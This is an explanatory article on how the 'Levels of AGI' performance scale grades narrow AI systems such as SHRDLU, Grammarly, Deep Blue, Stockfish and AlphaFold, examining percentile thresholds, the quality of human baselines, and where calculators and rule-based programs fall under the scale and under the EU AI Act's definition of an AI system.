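# How AI Performance Scales Classify Rule-Based Systems, Spelling Checkers, Chess Engines and Protein Predictors

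## A table that grades AI systems by performance and breadth

Performance scales for artificial intelligence (AI) sort computer systems into levels by how well they do a task compared with people. The bottom level usually holds programs that barely count as AI, or don't count at all, and the top level holds programs that no person can match. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best known of these scales. Its eight authors, all at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wanted to clarify what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the wide range of mental work that people do, including learning new kinds of work. But half of the paper's table of levels grades programs that do only one task or a few related ones, such as chess engines, spelling checkers and protein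 predictors.

The distinction between narrow and general AI is older than the table. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's work, as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the levels. CXOToday's *DeepMind Defines Artificial General Intelligence*, which retells an interview with him, reports that the term was meant to separate hypothetical machines from existing ones such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that the table graded much later.

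### Two axes

The table has six rows and two columns. The rows are levels of performance, which Morris and colleagues also call depth, and they rate how a system compares with people on a given task. The columns show generality, or breadth, which is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance threshold. One column is for narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks that must include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or requesting help when needed.

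The thresholds in the middle rows are percentiles. A program at the 90th percentile does the task at least as well as 90 percent of the people in the comparison group. Above level 1, that group includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. The current version of the narrow column is as follows.

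| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | Calculator software; compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | "Good old-fashioned AI", which manipulates symbols by explicit rules; simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Detectors of abusive language, such as Jigsaw's; the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; PaLI, which answers questions about pictures; IBM's quiz-playing Watson; leading language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple code |
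| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Spelling and grammar checkers such as Grammarly; image generators such as Imagen and DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue; AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold; AlphaZero; Stockfish |

Five of these programs represent the main kinds of system in the column. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970, took typed English commands about a simulated table of toy blocks. It moved the blocks as instructed and answered questions about them, but it could do nothing else.

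Grammarly is a commercial writing aid. It marks likely mistakes of spelling, grammar and punctuation in a text and suggests a correction for each.

Deep Blue, which ran on specialised IBM hardware, defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers maintain, and it runs on an ordinary laptop. Given a position, it returns the move it rates highest and a number showing which side stands better and by how much.

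AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists otherwise have to determine the shape by experiment, which can be slow and expensive. The two remaining systems near the top are also from DeepMind. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

The general column has the same thresholds but far fewer entries. Level 0 lists Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks that computers can't. Level 1, "Emerging AGI", lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, all language models or chatbots of 2023. Every cell from level 2 to level 5, artificial superintelligence (ASI), reads "not yet achieved". A general system's grade depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, so a model can be at level 1 overall and do much better on some of them.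 Language models therefore appear in both columns, as Emerging AGI and as competent narrow systems for short essays and simple code.

Some people in the industry now think those empty cells are out of date. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he thought AGI was there, referring to his company's model GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The standard for the top cell, ASI, is also disputed. The table requires ASI to outdo every individual human at a wide range of tasks, while *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, requires it to outdo large organisations of humans.

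### What "narrow" means

Writers on AI define "narrow" in different ways. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines artificial narrow intelligence as a system that performs a single function at human level or better, so the term includes a standard of performance. Morris and colleagues treat performance and breadth separately, so a system they call narrow can be bad at its one job. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, explains the two axes with chess, describing a program that plays badly as narrow and weak and Deep Blue as narrow and strong.

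An older way to distinguish narrow from general AI is to check whether a system can adapt when its task changes. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI as the historical antonym of AGI, and narrow systems as typically needing some human reprogramming or reconfiguration to stay as capable when their context or specification changes slightly. The table keeps this idea by requiring general systems to be able to learn new skills. Stockfish does not meet this requirement because it cannot learn draughts when a user asks it to.

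The table measures breadth coarsely, with only two columns. AlphaZero, which plays three games, is in the same column as AlphaFold, which Morris and colleagues describe as performing a single task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who criticize the table for treating generality as binary and propose five degrees instead.

### The principles behind the grades

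Before drawing up the table, Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions of AGI and extracted six principles that a good definition should meet. Three concern the scale itself, which should cover both generality and performance, focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks, and mark stages of progress rather than a single endpoint. The other three concern how to grade systems such as chess engines and grammar checkers.

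One principle behind the table is to judge capabilities, not processes. Morris and colleagues use this mainly to keep consciousness and human-like understanding out of the definition of AGI. It also means that a narrow system's level doesn't depend on whether programmers wrote its rules by hand or it learned from data. A rule-based program that filled in tax returns better than every accountant alive would belong at level 5. So the table must put simple rule-based systems at level 1 because of how well they perform, not because they are rule-based.

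Another principle is to judge systems by their potential, not their deployment. A system that can demonstrably do a task at a certain level is rated at that level, even if nobody has deployed it. The reason given is that deployment involves legal and social hurdles that have nothing to do with ability.

The last of the three is what psychologists call ecological validity, which means that the tasks in a test should resemble real tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons. Morris and colleagues accept that this may mean giving up some traditional AI metrics that are easy to automate. Chess programs do well by this standard because wins are easy to count and are what chess players care about. It is also easy to count the errors a grammar checker catches in a prepared list of sentences, but that count may not show whether it helps users write a better letter, which is what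 they want.

Potential and ecological validity can conflict, as the paper's one extended example of a narrow grade shows. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, is an expert system (level 3) when judged by its potential, because its pictures are better than most people could draw. They do not place it at level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced garbled text. In practice, they add, it may be merely competent (level 2), since most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work, and some bought prompts from specialists. They put it in the level 3 row, yet they conclude from the example that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance rather than idealised performance.

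The threshold for level 3 is the 90th percentile of *skilled* adults, which for drawing presumably means people who can draw. The reason given for DALL-E 2's rating, "better than most people could draw", is a much lower standard. DALL-E 2 may well have met the higher standard too, but this reason doesn't show that it did.

### The model of driving automation

The idea of numbered levels comes from a scale of driving automation published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The scale runs from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car drives itself under all conditions. Morris and colleagues say that scale made discussion of policy and progress on autonomous vehicles clearer, and they hoped their own levels would do the same for AGI.

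The performance levels resemble SAE's levels of driving automation less closely than the matching numbers suggest. SAE's levels describe how much of the driving the car takes over, not how well it drives compared with a person, so a car could in principle do all of the driving and do it worse than a careful person. Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for autonomy, which is closer to SAE's. They write that a level 5 self-driving car would probably be a narrow system at level 4 or 5 on their performance scale.

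### What the authors concede

According to the table's caption, the example systems are approximate and based on descriptions in the literature or the authors' own experience of using deployed systems. For the entries in the narrow column, then, nobody gave the same test to a program and a sample of skilled adults. The caption adds that an unambiguous classification would need a standardised benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with agreed scoring.

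The paper does not supply a benchmark. It describes building one as immensely complex work that should involve people from many organisations and disciplines. It leaves open which tasks should count towards generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some are compulsory. These gaps affect the general column most. Grading a narrow system requires only one well-defined task and a human baseline, which is the measured performance of the comparison group on that task under stated conditions. The paper gives no such baselines for its narrow examples.

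A rival list shows how much room this leaves for judgement. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives examples of narrow systems that ostensibly outperform all humans at the task they were designed for. These include AlphaFold, as in the table, but also Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which Morris and colleagues put one level lower, and Watson, which they put three levels lower. IBM built Deep Blue and Watson and has an obvious interest in their reputation. Google DeepMind is no more impartial, since it built three of the five programs in the top two rows of the narrow column.

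*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses several ways of deciding whether something is an AGI. It credits the levels with treating generality explicitly and being publicly documented, but finds that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification. It also finds that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

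Google DeepMind has since begun work on the missing measurements. Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, call the levels a first step and propose a protocol for testing systems on tasks that cover ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. People would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and each system's results would be plotted against the distribution of human results. They judge existing benchmarks insufficient for this, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build new ones. This work does not settle how to grade systems in the narrow column, because the protocol tests general ability and its human sample is a cross-section of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample would contain very few strong chess players and even fewer people who have tried to work out a protein's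 structure.

### Revisions since 2023

The paper first appeared as a preprint on 4 November 2023. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it as a position paper for its 2024 meeting, which required a slight change of title, and the authors posted their latest revision on 24 September 2025. Level 4 is named "Virtuoso" in an earlier version, *Levels of AGI* (2023), and "Exceptional" in the 2025 revision, but its threshold is still the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

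The narrow examples SHRDLU, Grammarly, Deep Blue, Stockfish and AlphaFold also have the same positions in the 2025 table as before. This is natural for Deep Blue and SHRDLU, which are historical systems that are no longer being developed. The makers of Stockfish and Grammarly keep changing them, but their entries still cite the 2023 versions.

### Three decisions behind every placement

Checking one of these placements requires deciding what the system's task is. Grammarly's task could be finding misspelt words, finding every error in a page of prose, or improving the page, and a program might be superhuman at one of these and mediocre at another.

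The grade also depends on the reference population, the people the program competes against. A chess program that beats 99 percent of the people who know the rules may lose to every grandmaster.

Someone also has to decide whether the program counts as AI. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level 0, "No AI". The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, calls pocket calculators "superhuman but narrow", which would be level 5 in the table. These ratings are at opposite ends of the scale, though no one disputes how well calculators do arithmetic.

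## What it means to beat a given percentage of people

The Levels of AGI table compares a program with an unskilled person at level 1, with adults who have the relevant skill at levels 2 to 4, and with all humans at level 5, so its percentages don't all refer to the same group of people.

The change of group at level 5 makes little difference, because a program that beats every skilled adult also beats everyone who lacks the skill. Only gifted children could still outperform it. The change between levels 1 and 2 matters far more, because someone who has never tried a task can be far worse at it than the median skilled person, and the table has no level between them.

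A grade also depends on who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues say who counts for English writing but not for chess or drawing. A chess program that beats 99 percent of the people who know the rules is at level 4 if all of them count as skilled. If only tournament players count, and most of them beat the program, it is at level 1.

The bar exam score of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how much a percentile can depend on the comparison group. OpenAI announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of candidates. That score was near the 90th percentile in a chart for the February exam in Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July. Among July candidates, the same score was at about the 68th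 percentile. Estimates from national data put it at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and slightly below the median of those who passed. If the skilled adults are the people who passed, GPT-4's score puts it at level 1 instead of level 3.

### Rare skills and common skills

Suppose 1 percent of adults have a certain skill, and all of them do the task better than everyone else. The median skilled adult is then in the top 0.5 percent of all adults. The 90th percentile of skilled adults corresponds to the top 0.1 percent, and the 99th percentile to the top 0.01 percent.

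Shares this small are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for AI systems, L = −log_B(p), where p is a share of the world's population and B is the base of the logarithm. With base 10, each extra point means that one-tenth as many people reach that level. The table below applies the formula with base 10 to the adults in the example and to a skill that every adult has.

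| Threshold | Share of all adults, if 1% have the skill | L | Share of all adults, if everyone has the skill | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2: 50th percentile of the skilled | 0.5% | 2.3 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Level 3: 90th percentile of the skilled | 0.1% | 3 | 10% | 1 |
| Level 4: 99th percentile of the skilled | 0.01% | 4 | 1% | 2 |

In general, if a share s of adults have the skill and the threshold is at percentile q of that group (written as a fraction), then L = −log₁₀(s) − log₁₀(1 − q). The rarity of the skill therefore raises all three thresholds by the same amount, 2 points in the example. Counting only the better half of the group as skilled raises each threshold by a further 0.3.

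Equal levels in Morris and colleagues' table therefore don't mean equally rare performance. Level 4 in a skill that everyone has is at 2 on the logarithmic scale, lower than level 2 in the rare skill. Level 1 also covers a wider range of performance than the name "Emerging" suggests. In the rare skill, a program that outperforms 99.4 percent of all adults is still at level 1, because it is worse than the median skilled adult.

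This example uses the formula to rank people, whereas Romero and colleagues use it to grade test questions. Their p is the share of the world's population who would answer a question correctly. The two uses agree only if people can be ranked in a single order of ability, so that anyone who can answer a hard question can answer all the easier ones.

Romero and colleagues aim to give "level 3" the same meaning in every kind of mental work. They calibrate the scales from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which grades each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. As a rule of thumb, one level up was supposed to mean that a tenth as many people would succeed. Romero and colleagues checked this against real people's results on school exams and reasoning tests.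 Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate the world's success rate from that of the group tested.

The method could be checked only on smaller extrapolations, from a subgroup to everyone who took the same test. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles, but 12 to 16 points on an international test of school mathematics and science.

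The estimated base is about 32 for volume (the amount of material in a question), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. Level 5 therefore means roughly one person in 34 million for volume but one in 3,500 for knowledge. For comprehension, the level is almost unrelated to how many people succeed. The figures for the highest levels are uncertain because the tests contain far fewer hard questions than easy ones, but they are still a good reason not to assume that a level means the same thing across tasks.

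### Why level 5 is hard to test

"100% of humans" has no finite value on the logarithmic scale. If a program outperforms everyone, the share of people who match it is zero, and L grows without limit as p approaches zero. The best person in a world of about 8 billion is at 9.9. A program that beats this person is somewhere above 9.9, and its rank among people can't show how far above. (Chess ratings can, because they come from the results of games.)

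Level 4 is therefore very wide, including both programs that lose to thousands of people and programs that lose only to the world champion. In the 1 percent example, it runs from 4 to 9.9, while levels 2 and 3 together span only 1.7 points.

A maximum is also much harder to estimate than a percentile. In a random sample of 1,000 people, about 100 score above the 90th percentile and about ten above the 99th, so replacing one person hardly changes the estimate of either. The maximum is a single person's score, so another sample would have a different best performer, and a larger sample would probably have a better one. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best score in their human sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The most demanding profile they define uses the 99th percentile instead.

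A higher percentile takes a larger sample to establish. Suppose a program beats all n skilled adults in a random sample. If a share p of all skilled adults could beat it, the chance that the sample includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/n. Beating 30 people out of 30 is enough to put a program at about the 90th percentile, and beating 300 out of 300 puts it at about the 99th. To show that fewer than one person in 8 billion could beat the program, a tester would need it to beat about 24 billion people.

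The practical alternative is to find the best people and test the program against them, as IBM did when Deep Blue played Kasparov. This works for chess because players are ranked publicly and many people have competed for a high rank. It does not work for tasks such as predicting protein structures, which have no human champion.

Even careful studies often use the best of a few people as their human baseline. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. The study recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks, with at least two for each, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. The best of three people drawn at random is, on average, at the 75th percentile of their group. These experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the group was strong. But beating the best of three such people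 does not show that a model is at the 90th percentile of experts, let alone superhuman.

The baseline that Burnell and colleagues propose, a cross-section of adults with at least an upper secondary education, is limited in a different way, because it sets a low bar for rare skills. If 1 percent of these adults have a skill, the 99th percentile of the sample is at 2 on the logarithmic scale, below the 2.3 that Morris and colleagues would require for level 2. A system could therefore reach the 99th percentile in Burnell and colleagues' framework but fall below the 50th in Morris and colleagues', although both frameworks are from Google DeepMind. A sample of 1,000 would also contain only about ten people with the skill, too few to determine their 90th percentile. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that any practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, and that a system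 at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny.

### How good published human baselines are

Many AI tests include a human score, and claims of "human-level" or "superhuman" performance are usually based on it. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found widespread problems with such scores. Samples were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answered different sets of questions, and reports gave no measure of uncertainty.

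For example, the Levels of AGI table puts PaLI at level 2 for visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce tests of this ability and found that 52 give no human score, and another 28 give one without saying how many people took part. Only one paper mentions a time limit for the people tested.

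Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. In their main experiment, 120 people answered 960 questions from ten existing tests, each with two possible answers. People saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and read the question either before or after it. They were right 67 percent of the time when they saw the picture briefly and then read the question, and 81 percent of the time when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 did better than people in the first of these conditions, but only 6 did better than people in the second. Seven models therefore beat the average person under one condition but not the other, and most papers don't report which condition they used.

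Published human scores can be too high as well as too low. On V*, a test of small details in large pictures, the published accuracy is 99 percent, but people in this experiment never averaged more than 61 percent, possibly in part because the picture had a fixed size on the screen and nobody could zoom in. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look at their own pace, since this is closest to how models take the test. They call the result a standardised reference and warn against treating it as the limit of what people can do.

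Earlier claims about language had similar problems. By 2023, AI systems had overtaken the human score on several popular tests of reading and language understanding, and some researchers described them as superhuman. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. But the systems had answered all the questions, while on most tasks the people had answered a sample of 100, which for one task was only 3 percent of the total.

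The people were mostly online workers, and on some tasks they had little reason to try hard. Pay was $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task and $23.75 on several others. To score people, most tasks used the majority vote of several of them, but one used the average of individual scores. The answer keys also contained mistakes. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key's answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". Such a mistake lowers a careful reader's score and may raise the score of a system that has picked up statistical quirks of the data.

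Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that these tests gave no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, or that people were still better. Their conclusion is about the tests and doesn't carry over to today's much stronger models, but it shows how loosely people used the word "superhuman". In chess it meant better than the world champion, while in language it could mean better than a few online workers on a small sample of questions.

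Tedeschi and colleagues also mention Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Morris and colleagues' rating of level 2 looks far too low if the task was playing *Jeopardy!*. They may have been thinking of answering questions more generally, but they don't say.

Better reporting would make errors of this kind easier to spot. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers without a human baseline explain why.

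### Average or worst-case performance

A program that does a task many times gets many scores, and a grade has to combine them. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines two ways to do this. One is the average score. The other is the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. If that fraction is 5 percent, the system can be relied on to reach this score 95 percent of the time.

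Average quality and the quality reached at least 95 percent of the time can rank the same competitors in opposite orders. If an image generator's pictures score 9 out of 10 in 90 percent of cases and 2 in the rest, its average is 8.3, which is higher than that of an illustrator whose work always scores 7. But the score reached at least 95 percent of the time is only 2 for the generator and 7 for the illustrator.

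Morris and colleagues mix these methods when they grade DALL-E 2. They place it at level 3 for the usual quality of its pictures and keep it out of level 4 because of its failures. They don't say how often a program must fail to drop a level, or whether human artists' mistakes count the same way. Skilled illustrators rarely draw a hand with six fingers, so DALL-E 2 would probably rank below most of them if judged by its worst pictures. It would rank much higher if judged by its best, which is also reasonable because a user can generate several pictures and throw away the bad ones. The suggestion that DALL-E 2 may be only at level 2 in practice uses another measure, what a typical user gets out of it.

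Morris and colleagues place DALL-E 2 at level 3 by the standard "better than most people", which is at only 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. The real threshold for level 3 is the 90th percentile of people who can draw. If one adult in ten can draw, that threshold is at 2.

For some tasks, the rules determine how much a failure matters. One bad move can lose a game of chess, so an engine's match results reflect its worst moves as well as its typical ones. Most tasks have no such rule, and an average score then hides how much performance varies between problems. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the language model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. This score doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

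People and programs also fail on different things. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, every model correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people got wrong, even when the people had seen the question first and had unlimited time. A test made up of the questions that people find hardest would therefore overstate how well the models do compared with people, and a test made up of the questions that the models get wrong would understate it.

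### Tools, speed and cost

Level 5 also depends on which tools people are allowed to use. A chess player who can consult Stockfish can play every move it suggests, so Stockfish no longer outperforms that player. The table's claim that Stockfish beats all humans must therefore refer to humans without a chess engine. It is less clear which tools to allow for other tasks. People who check spelling usually have a dictionary, and denying them one would make a spelling checker look better than it is.

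Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools in such tests, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. In their example, someone judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough should probably compare it with drivers who have modern driver-assistance systems, because that is the realistic alternative. Burnell and colleagues adopt a simpler rule, that people should have the same tools as the AI system. They point out that tools can change what a test measures. If a system may search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its ability to search.

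Jaffe and Sherburn follow nearly the same rule. Their human experts and AI models both designed experiments and handed them to the same AI coding agent, which wrote and ran the code. Both had 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours in total. The people could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so the study compares AI models with unaided human judgement, although many researchers now work with AI.

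The Levels of AGI table leaves out speed, which affects both human and AI scores. The online workers who provided the human score for SQuAD, a reading test, were advised to answer five questions in two minutes, and some might have done better with more time. Burnell and colleagues argue that response speed should be measured for every ability, since a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late is no use. Majumdar goes further and includes limits on time, computing power and tool use in the definition of performance, so a score reported without these limits is incomplete.

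Jaffe and Sherburn's results show how much the choice of measure matters. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best model they tested, needed less than half as much computing time as the human baseline to reach the same score, though the margin of error was wide (1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient). The leading models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their performance relative to the experts, measured by the quality of the final result regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

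Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts, but the levels in the table don't depend on cost. A program that does a job as well as the median skilled adult is at level 2 whether it costs more than that person or almost nothing.

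## Calculators and rule-based systems: what counts as AI, and how well rules can perform

Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level 0, "No AI", although their own criteria seem to make it superhuman.

### The case for a superhuman calculator

The argument is short:

1. A narrow system's level depends on its results compared with people's, and not on its method.
2. Calculator software does arithmetic better than any person.
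3. So calculator software is superhuman narrow AI.

Step 1 is Morris and colleagues' principle of judging capabilities, not processes. Step 2 is less obvious, because a careful person with paper and enough time can multiply 317 by 913 and get 289,421, the same answer as the calculator. If only accuracy counts, the calculator ties with the person and doesn't outperform them. It does outperform people if speed counts, or if the test is long enough for them to make slips.

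A person could even beat a cheap pocket calculator on some problems. In 1980 Shakuntala Devi, an Indian mental calculator, multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds. The product has 26 digits, so a calculator with a ten-digit display could only have shown a rounded answer. But calculator software easily handles numbers that long, and it would almost certainly beat any person in a timed test of a thousand multiplications.

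Arithmetic is also hard to dismiss as unimportant, since people used to do it for a living. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction on a peak. The water reached the lowlands first and drove out human calculators and record clerks. In this picture, a calculator differs from a chess engine mainly in how early it overtook people.

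The weak point is the word "AI" in step 3. Level 0 has no performance threshold, and its example in the general column is Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose workers may be very good at their tasks. Level 0 is therefore better read as "off the scale" than as the bottom of the scale. On this reading, Morris and colleagues don't grade calculators, so they aren't claiming that a calculator is worse at its job than SHRDLU was at moving toy blocks. In a separate table on autonomy, they also class text editors and paint programs as non-AI.

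This reply works only if there is some way to tell AI from other software, and the paper doesn't provide one. The test can't be based on performance, because the calculator would pass, so it must depend on how a program works or how people regard it.

### Learning, inference and the AI effect

Three tests for what counts as AI are common, and four programs are enough to try them on: a calculator, a compiler, a spelling checker that looks up each word in a list, and a chess program that judges positions by hand-written rules.

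One test for AI is whether the program learns from data. This excludes calculators, compilers and word lists, but it also excludes the chess program and Deep Blue, whose evaluation of positions was largely hand-written. It excludes SHRDLU and nearly everything else at level 1 as well. A spreadsheet that fits a straight line to last year's sales would count as AI, because the slope of the line comes from the data.

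Another test is whether the program infers or searches, which means that it draws conclusions from facts and rules or tries out alternatives. The chess program passes easily, since it examines huge numbers of possible moves. The word list fails. The calculator probably fails as well, because it follows a fixed procedure with nothing to try out, though the boundary is not sharp. (Long division by hand involves guessing a digit and correcting it.)

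Compilers are hard to classify. A compiler parses a program into its grammatical parts, much as SHRDLU did with English sentences. Many compilers also work out what kind of data a variable holds when the programmer hasn't specified it (type inference), and some search for an efficient way to fit variables into a processor's few fast storage slots. If SHRDLU counts as AI because it parsed and searched, it is hard to see why such a compiler does not.

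The last test is whether the task seems to need intelligence, and the answer changes over time. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a pattern, known as the "AI effect", in which people stop treating an ability as evidence of intelligence once a machine has it. A saying credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand it.

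People employed as "computers" once did calculations, and skilled programmers turned formulas into machine instructions. By the standards of that time, calculators and compilers would both count as AI. Tesler's standard would exclude both, but it would also exclude Stockfish and leave the table's entire narrow column empty. The table fits neither standard, since it includes SHRDLU and Deep Blue, which are decades old and well understood, but leaves out calculators.

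| Test | Calculator | Compiler | Word-list lookup | Chess program with hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from data | No | No | No | No |
| Infers or searches | Probably not | Often | No | Yes |
| Does a task that once seemed to need intelligence | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Does a task that no machine has done before | No | No | No | No |
| Place in the Levels of AGI table | Level 0 | Level 0 | Not listed | Level 4 (Deep Blue) |

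The inference test comes closest to the table's placements and is wrong only on compilers. SHRDLU and compilers are probably placed differently because SHRDLU came out of an AI laboratory, while compilers came from people trying to make computers easier to program.

Some philosophers defend the AI effect, arguing that people who reclassify a task may have noticed a real distinction rather than simply raised the standard for AI. Many people expected that a machine would need something like human insight to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it mostly by searching very fast, which showed them that chess requires less than they had thought. That is a decent reason to stop calling a chess program intelligent, but its performance level should stay the same because it wins as many games as before.

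### Where European law draws the line

European Union legislators also had to decide what counts as AI, because most of the AI Act of 2024 applies only to AI systems. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says the definition really matters, since fines for practices the Act prohibits can reach 7 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its input how to produce results such as forecasts, text or decisions. The legislators chose inference as the test. Because adaptation is optional, a system can count as AI without learning anything after its release.

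Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" that execute operations automatically. It also lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make inference possible. The logic- and knowledge-based approaches infer from knowledge that people have encoded. These two parts are hard to reconcile, because a person who encodes medical knowledge as rules has defined the rules.

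The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify software that follows fixed instructions without any "learning, reasoning or modelling" as basic data processing, which falls outside the definition. Their examples include database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and a program that calculates an average from a survey. They don't mention pocket calculators or compilers, but a calculator clearly belongs with the spreadsheets.

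The chess program in paragraph 48 uses minimax, the classic method for two-player games. It lists its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each line using rules of thumb about such things as material and king safety. Then it works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move whose worst outcome is best.

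The European Commission places this program outside the definition, under the heading of classical heuristics, because it applies predefined rules, needs no prior learning from data, and may adapt and generalise less well than AI systems that learn from experience. In paragraph 41, which introduces these exclusions, the Commission says more cautiously that such systems can infer "in a narrow manner" and *may* fall outside the definition because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. Still, a program like Deep Blue would be at level 4 in the Levels of AGI table and probably would not count as AI under the guidelines.

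Paragraph 48 fits badly with the rest of the document. Paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, and minimax is a search method. Paragraph 23 makes learning after deployment optional, while the complaint about the chess program is largely that it doesn't learn.

Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, also get mixed treatment. Paragraph 39 gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell them from the others. One possible distinction is between a program that chains rules together to reach new conclusions and one that displays a fixed flow chart.

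Two further exclusions are relevant to grading AI by performance. Under paragraph 42, long-established use can be a sign that an optimisation system does no more than basic data processing, which comes close to writing the AI effect into law. Paragraph 49 excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could achieve, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. So performance helps decide what counts as AI in Europe, but only for the lowest-performing systems.

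In Conventus Law's article *EU*, lawyers at the firm Linklaters object that the guidelines leave much unclear and raise more questions than they answer. But they add that this may not matter much in practice, because the technology behind the most heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

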